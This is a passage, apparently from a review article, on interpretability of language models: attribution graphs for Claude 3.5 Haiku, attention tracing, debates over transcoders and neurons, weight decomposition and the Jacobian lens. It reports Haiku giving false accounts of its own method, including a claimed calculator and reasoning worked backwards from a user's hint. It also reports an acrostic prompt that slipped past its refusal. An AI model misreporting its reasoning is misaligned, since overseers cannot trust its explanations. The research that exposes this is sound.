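To test the graph, the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6. The last-digit path collapsed, while the size estimate stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features instead weakened the size estimate and left the last digit alone. These results support the separation of the two paths well, but how the paths combine after such damage is less clear. With the final 6 suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, as it would if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. The same reasoning predicts 92 when the final 9 is suppressed, but the model answered 91. Ameisen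 and colleagues also warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

The same 6-and-9 feature is also active in texts with no plus sign, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volumes are numbered by year from 1960, so the year of publication is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This time the last digit was the one that the new feature's label implied.

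When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but the graph contains nothing like these steps. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, and learned to add through a separate process that gave it no access to its own method.

### Rhymes, unknown names and invented reasoning

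The other case studies also pair a graph with interventions, though the strength of the evidence varies. In the best known, Haiku completes the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that the team had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme at the end. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break produced a line ending in "habit", and adding "green" produced one ending in "green". The model was also writing towards its ending, since the "rabbit" features helped to select the earlier word "like".

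Across 25 other poems, injecting a planned word made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found planning features in only about half the poems they examined, which could mean that the transcoder missed some or that the model doesn't always plan. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a later study of rhyming by Hanna and Ameisen that sets two conditions for planning, both of which the rabbit example meets. The model must represent the word before writing it, and this representation must affect which word it writes.

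A circuit for familiar names helps explain some hallucinations. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it can't find such a person. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. For Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress this group, and the model replies "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a sport at random, chess in one case. A similar failure occurred without any intervention when Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and suppressing them eventually made the model decline to answer. This account is incomplete because the interventions had to be strong, and activating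 the "unknown name" features for Michael Jordan did not make the model refuse.

To compare languages, the team asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found 27 features in the groups that the languages appeared to share. Of these, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to survive pruning in all three graphs. When the team replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in French or Chinese, though the new features had to be set to about six times their normal strength. English still has a special position, since the shared features for "large" often promote the English word more strongly than the words in the other languages.

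In another case, Haiku read a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, and suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt didn't contain the word. Suppressing them made the model ask about appetite instead, which fits a competing diagnosis. Another prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words. Haiku spelled the word out and at first failed to refuse. According to the graph, it had assembled the letters separately without combining them into the concept of a bomb.

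Researchers could also use the graphs to distinguish written reasoning that reflected the model's computation from reasoning made up to fit. When Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote out steps that matched the computation in the graph. It could not compute the cosine of 23,423. In one run, the user suggested an answer, and the graph showed the model working backwards, dividing that answer by 5 to get an intermediate value that it then presented as the result of a calculation. When the suggested answer changed, the model changed its reasoning to match, but it still found the correct square root when given a false hint. In another run with no hint, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator. The graph contained no trace of a real calculation, but this is weaker evidence than the backward reasoning because the method misses a good deal of the model's computation.

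### What a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes chosen from that quarter, and they cover only a small fraction of what the model does with the prompt. The cases show that certain mechanisms exist but give little evidence of how common those mechanisms are.

A successful graph also takes time to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues say that a practiced reader can often spot the key mechanism within ten minutes and see the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. Anthropic estimated a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. Models now write thousands of words of reasoning, and each output token would need its own graph.

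Because the method freezes attention, its graphs show what information moved between positions but not why. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has an arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it omits the step that matches the second "Aunt" with the first, which is central to how an induction head works. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model answered B because it attended to option B, but not why it attended to that option. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in cases like these.

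Error nodes can hide just as much of the computation. One prompt used scrambled spelling to ask for malicious software, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal. Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity affects the answer. Haiku names Michael Jordan's sport partly because its "can't answer" features are off. The researchers found this by comparing two prompts, which works only if someone already suspects what to look for.

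It's also hard to combine graphs into a general account. The transcoder has weights that don't depend on the prompt, but many connect features that are never active together and so have no effect in practice. Dictionaries also divide concepts too finely. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active in all of them. Two graphs could therefore show the same mechanism but share few nodes.

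### Explaining attention

Anthropic's team addressed the most obvious gap within four months. Before scaling, the attention score between positions i and j depends on the two residual-stream vectors through a learned matrix W. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use sparse autoencoders to write both vectors as sums of features, with activities fₘ and gₙ and directions dₘ and dₙ. The score then splits into pairs:

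score = xᵢ · W xⱼ ≈ Σₘ Σₙ fₘ gₙ (dₘ · W dₙ)

Each term shows how much a pair of features, one at each position, raises or lowers the attention between the two positions. A second calculation measures how much each head contributed to an arrow in the graph.

For the Aunt Sally prompt, this recovers the missing step. Earlier heads mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle, and later heads at the final "Aunt" attend to names, especially those marked this way. When the researchers removed the marking from the later heads' input, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunt names. They had to alter 3–10% of all heads to get this result, probably because other heads take over when one stops attending.

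When Haiku is given three options for the year the Second World War ended, some of its attention heads attend to the option carrying "correct answer" features. Moving those features to another option changed Haiku's choice. It is still unclear how Haiku identifies 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscure the earlier steps.

The most surprising result came from asking the model whether a banana is yellow. One set of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The team had expected the model to retrieve the banana's colour and compare it with "yellow", but found no clear evidence that it did. The same heads behaved similarly on "18+5=23?", again with no clear sign that the model had first computed the sum. A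 model may therefore check an answer quite differently from how it produces one.

This extension uses sparse autoencoders in every layer instead of transcoders, so influences through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the exact prompt. It also explains the attention score for each pair of positions separately, although positions compete for attention, and a researcher still has to look by hand for whatever kept a head from attending elsewhere.

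### Tools for other researchers

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library for models with public weights, and an online viewer. The library computes attribution graphs using ready-made transcoders and lets users change features to test them. Researchers from Anthropic, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and two other organisations then collaborated on replications and extensions, which Neuronpedia, the viewer's host, published. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used the library to study whether models share representations across languages.

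Training a cross-layer transcoder still takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 3,800 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for an open model with 9 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library intended to make this training easier to scale. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to models that take images as well as text, using simpler transcoders that each cover one layer.

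Researchers have found it harder to remove the human labour than to reduce the computation. In the vision-language study, experts still derive the final circuit from each graph. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic ways of grouping features and found none that covered all the groupings they needed. The probe-prompting paper offers a method for grouping and labelling features automatically. A faster way to read graphs would help, but it would not recover mechanisms missing from the graph or remove those that are artifacts of the transcoder.

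### Does the replacement compute in the same way?

A transcoder learns to match outputs, but different procedures can produce the same output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that if agreement in behaviour is the standard for faithfulness, two mechanisms that always agree in tests count as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other.

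This objection is right about the 50% figure and the reconstruction error. It is weaker against the Sacramento experiment, where the researchers changed the original model and observed that model's answer. The transcoder also has to match the MLP outputs at every layer, which rules out many alternative procedures. But the interventions test the broad effects of groups of features, while a graph describes the computation in much finer detail.

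Ameisen and colleagues tested graphs of their 18-layer model by ablating features one at a time and comparing the effects on later features with those the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match in order. They also made the same change in the original model and in the corrected replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Short stretches of a graph are therefore more reliable than long chains, unless someone has tested the chain directly.

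Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructed a case where a transcoder goes wrong. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in its input, using two simple neurons per number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The transcoder learned this solution when it was trained on random inputs. Olah then repeated one particular input, with ones in its first three places and zeros elsewhere, many times in the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this input and produced the whole answer, even though the original network had not memorised it. This happened because the sparsity penalty was lower for one special feature than for three general ones. Real training data is full of repeated passages, so the same thing could happen in a language model's transcoder, and a researcher reading the graph would wrongly conclude that the model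 had memorised the passage.

Olah suggests fixing this by also matching the Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. This removed the false feature in the toy network. But Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in a real model, because superposition would add effects to the Jacobian that aren't worth copying.

Cross-layer transcoders can also turn a computation of several steps into a sum of single steps, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* finds by training them on a small logical network whose workings are known. If A causes B and B causes C, an early feature can write both B and C, so the graph shows A causing C directly, even though the output is still correct. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar in the Copenhagen example, where features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce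 each other in a graph made with separate transcoders but not in the cross-layer one.

This bias should make a graph more likely to omit a real intermediate step than to invent one, so it gives little reason to doubt the Texas step in the Dallas case, which also passed the substitution test. The direct path from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, since a transcoder that skips steps could have produced it.

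The most direct challenge to transcoders comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), by researchers with ties to Anthropic. The paper examined 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many of their features closely copy single neurons. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for 58% of all feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. The copies reappeared when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, and they matched the Jacobian of the original MLP. The other features varied more between training runs and matched the Jacobian poorly.

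Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model without a transcoder. They kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained one linear map to correct the result. This replacement model's next-token probabilities were closer to the original model's than those of the transcoder version, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore improves its reconstruction but has little effect on the model's predictions. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons without this correction were clearly worse than transcoders on every measure they used.

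Neurons did not outperform transcoder features on every measure. Their weaker activations still mix several meanings, and for specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase about 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. The 2026 tests also did not include the transcoder that Anthropic built for Haiku. Still, a graph made of neurons describes parts that the model actually has, rather than features that may exist only in the replacement model.

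## Goodfire's direct study of neurons and weights

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders became popular because researchers thought a network's own neurons were too tangled to read. Nick Cammarata helped produce the early evidence for this view but now rejects it. His October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field mistook flaws in old models and tools for superposition, the storing of more features than neurons in overlapping directions. If so, researchers can study neurons directly, without a second network to untangle them first. He calls this a working hypothesis.

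### Two old examples

Cammarata now thinks that InceptionV1's cat-and-car neuron, the best-known polysemantic neuron, detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) reports that fox faces, rising flames and jets of water also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes suppress it. The response to flames would be unexpected if the neuron stored cats and cars as two unrelated concepts.

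In 2020, Cammarata and his co-authors had ruled out the idea that the neuron detects a shared trait, because the images they generated to excite it showed whiskers and fur. According to 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the training set contains so many cats and dogs that these details tend to appear in generated images whatever shape the neuron detects. Cammarata's team later generated images that activate the network more like real ones do, and also looked at what suppressed the neuron.

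The other example was a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Olah and Cammarata found it in 2019 and took it as evidence of superposition. They thought the network stored the car feature in a combination of neurons so that later neurons could recover it. But Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. After tracing and ablating the circuit, his team concluded that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, which helps in recognising both cars and dogs. He calls this ordinary composition, in which neurons for separate properties jointly describe an object. Olah had already distinguished composition from superposition in *Distributed Representations* (2023).

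Cammarata says this was the only circuit of its kind he saw, and that he knows of no other published example. Without this example, there is less evidence that trained networks use superposition, but the toy models of 2022 still show that a small network can use it.

### Retraining the image model

If InceptionV1 had too few neurons for its features, as the superposition account implies, its last layer should stay hard to interpret unless the network gets bigger. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but added standard improvements from later image models, such as connections that carry information past a layer. The share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99–100%. He concludes that the old architecture had overloaded the later layers, and that weak tools had made them look even harder to interpret.

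He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. A neuron that responds to many kinds of car in a small network splits into several neurons for specific cars in a larger one. This is good evidence that lack of room didn't cause the mess in InceptionV1, but it's less informative about language models, which have far more to represent than an image classifier.

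In a harsher test, Cammarata cut one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons responded to a broader range of features, but the features were still related. According to 雷峰网, one neuron detected curves at different angles that had previously taken ten detectors, and two others detected circles. Cammarata argues that under superposition, neurons in such a small layer should have combined unrelated features.

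That conclusion seems premature. In the toy models, features overlapped only if they were rare. Nearly every photograph contains curves, so the superposition hypothesis doesn't clearly predict that features would overlap here. Shrinking a layer that detects rare things would be a better test.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata's alternative, "recursive generalization", is that a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects as it develops during training, and then things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, although each thing it learned to detect is related to the one before.

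In the essay, an image neuron's meanings run from yellow rapeseed flowers to other yellow objects, round objects, dogs in fields of flowers and finally broccoli. A person can connect almost any two things with enough intermediate steps, so the explanation needs evidence that the neuron picked up its meanings in that order. Saved copies of a model from different points in training can provide that evidence, and Cammarata says the pattern has held everywhere he has looked.

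Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition may exist elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, because the residual stream needs compression much more and overlap everywhere would create too much interference. If so, researchers would still need probes or dictionaries to read the residual stream. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition only one explanation for it. A network's features could be at right angles to each other, with no overlap, and still not line up with its neurons.

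### How many neurons make sense?

Few neurons in language models seemed interpretable at first. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer model for interpretability on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

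For his essay, Cammarata's team audited Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". They preliminarily estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while they do not yet understand 2–4%. They report similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3. DeepTech深科技 cautions that the 1.7% and the 90% are not directly comparable, because the models, tools and criteria all differ.

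The 90% also depends on where the auditors set their thresholds. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. If weak activations count, these neurons have several related jobs. An imperfect tool can also make a neuron appear to have more jobs than it does. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations occurred just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata looked more closely at strong activations in small samples, and puts the share that aren't arbitrary mixtures at about 97%. He doesn't think a single score matters much, but kept one in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without it.

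A better test is whether a description predicts which new texts will activate the neuron. For 200 randomly chosen neurons, AI agents used each description to write texts that should activate the neuron and similar texts that shouldn't. The similar texts help identify descriptions that are too broad. Among the descriptions the team could evaluate, 76% of the texts that should activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the similar texts.

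### Neurons with a gate

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token.

Its neurons, like those of most recent language models, are more complicated than the ReLU neurons of early transformers. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream x:

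a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The neuron then adds a times its own fixed output vector w to the residual stream. The first reading acts as a gate. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, and it never falls below about −0.28. If both readings have a size of 3 and 2 respectively, their signs give four cases:

| g · x | u · x | Activation a | Effect |
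|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | adds w strongly |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | subtracts w strongly |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | subtracts w weakly |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 | adds w weakly |

In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a tool for examining these neurons and found that a neuron sometimes does quite different things in the four cases. Someone who collects only the texts with the highest positive activations will miss at least half of what such a neuron does.

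### Pruning the weak activations

Tigges and colleagues first asked how many activations the model needs. At each layer and token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. For example, a loss of 2.0 would rise to 2.058, and the probability of the correct next token would typically fall by about 6%.

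This suggests that a description of a neuron can focus on its strong activations, those above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But an average over ordinary text can hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues restored reasoning after pruning by bringing back "double-negative" activations, the last case in the table. These are usually small because the gate is nearly closed, so some weak activations matter.

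### Modes and descriptions

To find out what a neuron does, Tigges and colleagues trace a subcircuit for each activation they study, rather than relying only on similarities between the texts that activate the neuron. The subcircuit consists of the earlier neurons that drove the activation and the later neurons that used its output. They then group similar subcircuits into "modes". Because this grouping depends on the part the neuron plays, texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode, and the same word can belong to two modes.

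Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest had a few modes. For example, a neuron for Colorado had a rare mode for "Tornado". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They also use random directions as a baseline, a sensible control because a method that groups subcircuits might find a tidy set of modes for any direction.

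AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in four ways. In the detection test, a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. This test is fairly easy, because even a description as vague as "American geography" would help the judge separate passages about Colorado from random ones. The mode-classification test is more specific because it concerns the neuron's different modes, not just whether it fires.

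In the simulation test, a model predicts the neuron's activation token by token from the description. The researchers removed the real neuron, which damaged the predictions of the neuron's own model, and inserted the simulated values instead. In the neuron's high-activation range, this repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible simulation could have repaired. Since the score depends on the effect on the model, it is a better measure of whether the description captures what the neuron contributes.

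In the last test, input synthesis, agents used the descriptions to write new texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions clearly capture what makes these neurons fire very strongly, though such strong firing may be rare in normal use.

### What neurons add to the output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached similar conclusions at Anthropic, the organisation most associated with dictionaries. They looked at what each neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, John. In both cases it pushes the model's output towards "John", although it looks polysemantic when judged only by its inputs.

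In the cases Goodfire sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, though it could still add unrelated concepts on different occasions. A neuron's output also keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, so layers seem to represent concepts in similar ways.

However, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it, but no single description explains the answer.

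*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests practical uses of neurons. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods, so a described neuron can help control a behaviour without extra training.

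### How far the results extend

Outside researchers gave the October essay a mixed reception. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises their comments to MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Others were enthusiastic, and The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

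Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. His 90% and Hilton's 0.01% conflict less than they seem to, because a label for a neuron is a small part of an explanation of how thousands of neurons produce an answer. The companion paper, which came out three weeks after these comments, partly answers the complaint that the essay was only a hunch.

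The paper's measurements of sparsity come from one model. The group inneratom-ai therefore repeated the pruning test on 23 open models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep. In all four families of dense models, which use every neuron on every token, larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons per token rose:

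| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Nobody can read 286,000 labels per token, even if every neuron has a clear one. Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used an average of 235 features per token, though with considerable error. Explaining one answer may require far fewer neurons than predicting well in general. inneratom-ai credits the research lab Transluce with showing in 2025 that neuron circuits can be both sparse and faithful.

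The main figure for Goodfire's model, 7.8% of active neurons kept, also leaves out an always-active expert that Tigges and colleagues did not prune. Counting that expert raises the share to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them for the same loss, which is still sparse but noticeably less so than 7.8%.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons in an expert looked selective largely because the router had already sent them similar tokens. They looked almost as selective when the group sorted the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead. The router in Goodfire's model depends much less on which token it is sorting, so the same may not be true there.

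testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises another difficulty. Researchers want to understand models largely in order to anticipate surprising behaviour, so a method should work on surprising text. The post suggests testing it on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, nonsense, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It also proposes a simple standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt. This is a fair challenge to the 95% figure in particular. Descriptions based on ordinary text are most likely to fail on a neuron's rare modes, and an unusual prompt may be exactly what activates them.

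### Splitting the weights

Goodfire also uses methods other than studying neurons. Its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, expects researchers to need several tools, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He considers MLPs already fairly sparse and tractable, but would use other methods for the residual stream and favours parameter decomposition for attention.

This method splits a model's weights, whereas a sparse autoencoder splits its activations. It looks for a set of pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input and each as simple as possible. Here is an invented example with a matrix of four weights:

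W = [2 1; 1 2] = [1.5 1.5; 1.5 1.5] + [0.5 −0.5; −0.5 0.5]

Semicolons separate the rows. Suppose the only inputs are multiples of (1, 1) and (1, −1). For (1, 1), the first piece gives the full answer, (3, 3), and the second gives zero. For (1, −1), the first piece gives zero and the second gives the full answer, (1, −1). Each input therefore needs only one piece. If the matrix were split by rows, with one row for each output, each input would need both pieces, because both outputs are active for both inputs. The method can therefore find a mechanism that runs across several units.

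In early 2025, Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into pieces. For each input, they estimated how much each piece influenced the output, ran the network with only the most influential pieces, and trained the pieces so that the output matched the full network's. The method worked on toy networks with known mechanisms, including one with features in superposition, so it doesn't require Cammarata to be right. But each piece had as many parameters as the whole network, which made the method too computationally demanding for large models.

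In June 2025, Goodfire published a stochastic version by Bushnaq and colleagues under the title *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*. It uses much smaller pieces, each the product of one input direction and one output direction. A small added network estimates how important each piece is on a given input, with a number s between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by

m = s + (1 − s)r

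where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential piece, with s = 1, always stays at full strength. A piece with s = 0 can have any strength from zero to full, and the output must still come out right. This is a stricter test than simply deleting the piece, because it must not matter how much of it remains. The 2025 experiments still used small networks, though somewhat larger ones than before.

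Goodfire has since developed a version called VPD. It found fewer live pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons, which Linsefors cites as a reason to doubt superposition in MLPs. If the neurons stored many more mechanisms in overlapping directions, one would expect more pieces. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because a method that rewards using few pieces could also merge mechanisms or miss some.

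### Memorised text and general computation

Another Goodfire study from 2025, by Jack Merullo and colleagues, also splits weights, but aims to separate memorised text from computation that many inputs share. It uses the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in some direction. For a small change δ in the weights θ of a trained model,

loss(θ + δ) ≈ loss(θ) + ½ δᵀHδ

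where H is the matrix of curvatures. A direction that stores one memorised passage has a high curvature on that passage and almost none on other text. With invented numbers, if one passage in 1,000 has a curvature of 100 in some direction and the others have none, the average is 0.1. A general skill with a curvature of only 1 on every passage has an average of 1. Sorting directions by average curvature therefore puts general skills near the top and memorised passages near the bottom, and nobody has to label the passages first.

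When Merullo and colleagues removed the low-curvature directions, language models recited much less of their training data. The models largely kept their ability to reason logically and answer questions from a supplied text. However, they became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts from memory, so the edit removed more than verbatim passages. The damage to arithmetic fits the table-like step that Anthropic had found in Haiku's addition circuit. But the two studies used different models, and arithmetic might also suffer because small errors in the weights can spoil an exact answer.

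## The Jacobian lens and the concepts a model can report

A neuron or a dictionary feature means little to a reader until someone has described it. Lens methods skip this step by translating an activation directly into words from the model's own vocabulary. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to a middle layer as if it were the last:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

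Here h is the residual stream at one layer and position, norm rescales it as the model does before its output, W is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The logit lens relies on a word having the same direction in every layer, which is roughly true near the end of the model but not earlier. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on a prompt with the answer "red" and the unstated middle step "Mars". In the later layers, the logit lens listed both words. Below layer 58, on their depth scale of 0 to 100, it listed fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

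The tuned lens corrects for the change of direction by fitting a linear map and a constant vector for each layer to match the model's final output. This rewards predicting the answer early. On the same prompt, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards and moved "Mars" down the list. In the first third of the model, nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant vector, which is the same for every input. The tuned lens predicts the next token well but is a poor guide to what the model represents in its intermediate layers.

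### From effects on the output to a list of words

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from causes instead of predictions. Suppose a researcher adds a small vector δ to the residual stream hₗ at layer l and position t. At the same position or a later one, t′, the final residual stream z changes by approximately

change in z(t′) ≈ [∂z(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)] δ

The matrix in brackets is a Jacobian, and it differs from one text to another. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts, each 128 tokens long, from text like a model's pretraining data:

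Jₗ = average of ∂z(t′) / ∂hₗ(t), over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all prompts

This leaves one fixed matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers that follow:

J-lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

If Jₗ left the activation unchanged, this would be the logit lens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers take z from the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the score for a single word as the inner product of the activation with a fixed direction, called the word's J-lens vector, divided by a number that is the same for every word.

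The averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from the use of a concept in one context. Suppose, as an invented example, that a small push in some direction raises the score of "8" by 0.9 in one of 100 contexts, a question about spiders' legs, and has no effect on "8" in the others. The same push raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in 50 of the contexts and has no effect on it in the other 50. The average increases are 0.009 for "8" and 0.15 for "spider", so the lens associates the direction with "spider".

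Counting effects on later positions also matters. In a review for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda explains that when a model reads "Michael Jordan", "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but quite likely to come up later, so a lens that considers only the next word can easily miss it.

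*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the average favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across contexts, and that such a direction may explain almost none of the variance in the activations or almost all of it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) interprets the readout as an expectation about future output and breaks it down into predictions of a few concepts over a short stretch of text.

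Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. On two-step factual questions, ablating its directions changed the output about twice as much as ablating those of the other lenses. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The researchers regard this as a good sign, which is reasonable because a lens that skips to the answer doesn't show the steps before it.

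### The J-space and the swap

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, so some combination of them can usually produce any activation. The J-space is therefore restricted to the set of activations that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can produce when added together in positive amounts. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in that set. In Sonnet 4.5, these components never explained more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activations, beyond what random directions would explain.

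To test what a concept does, the researchers swap it for another. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors of the two concepts. The pseudoinverse V† gives the amounts c of each vector in the activation h, and σ exchanges the two amounts:

c = V†h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

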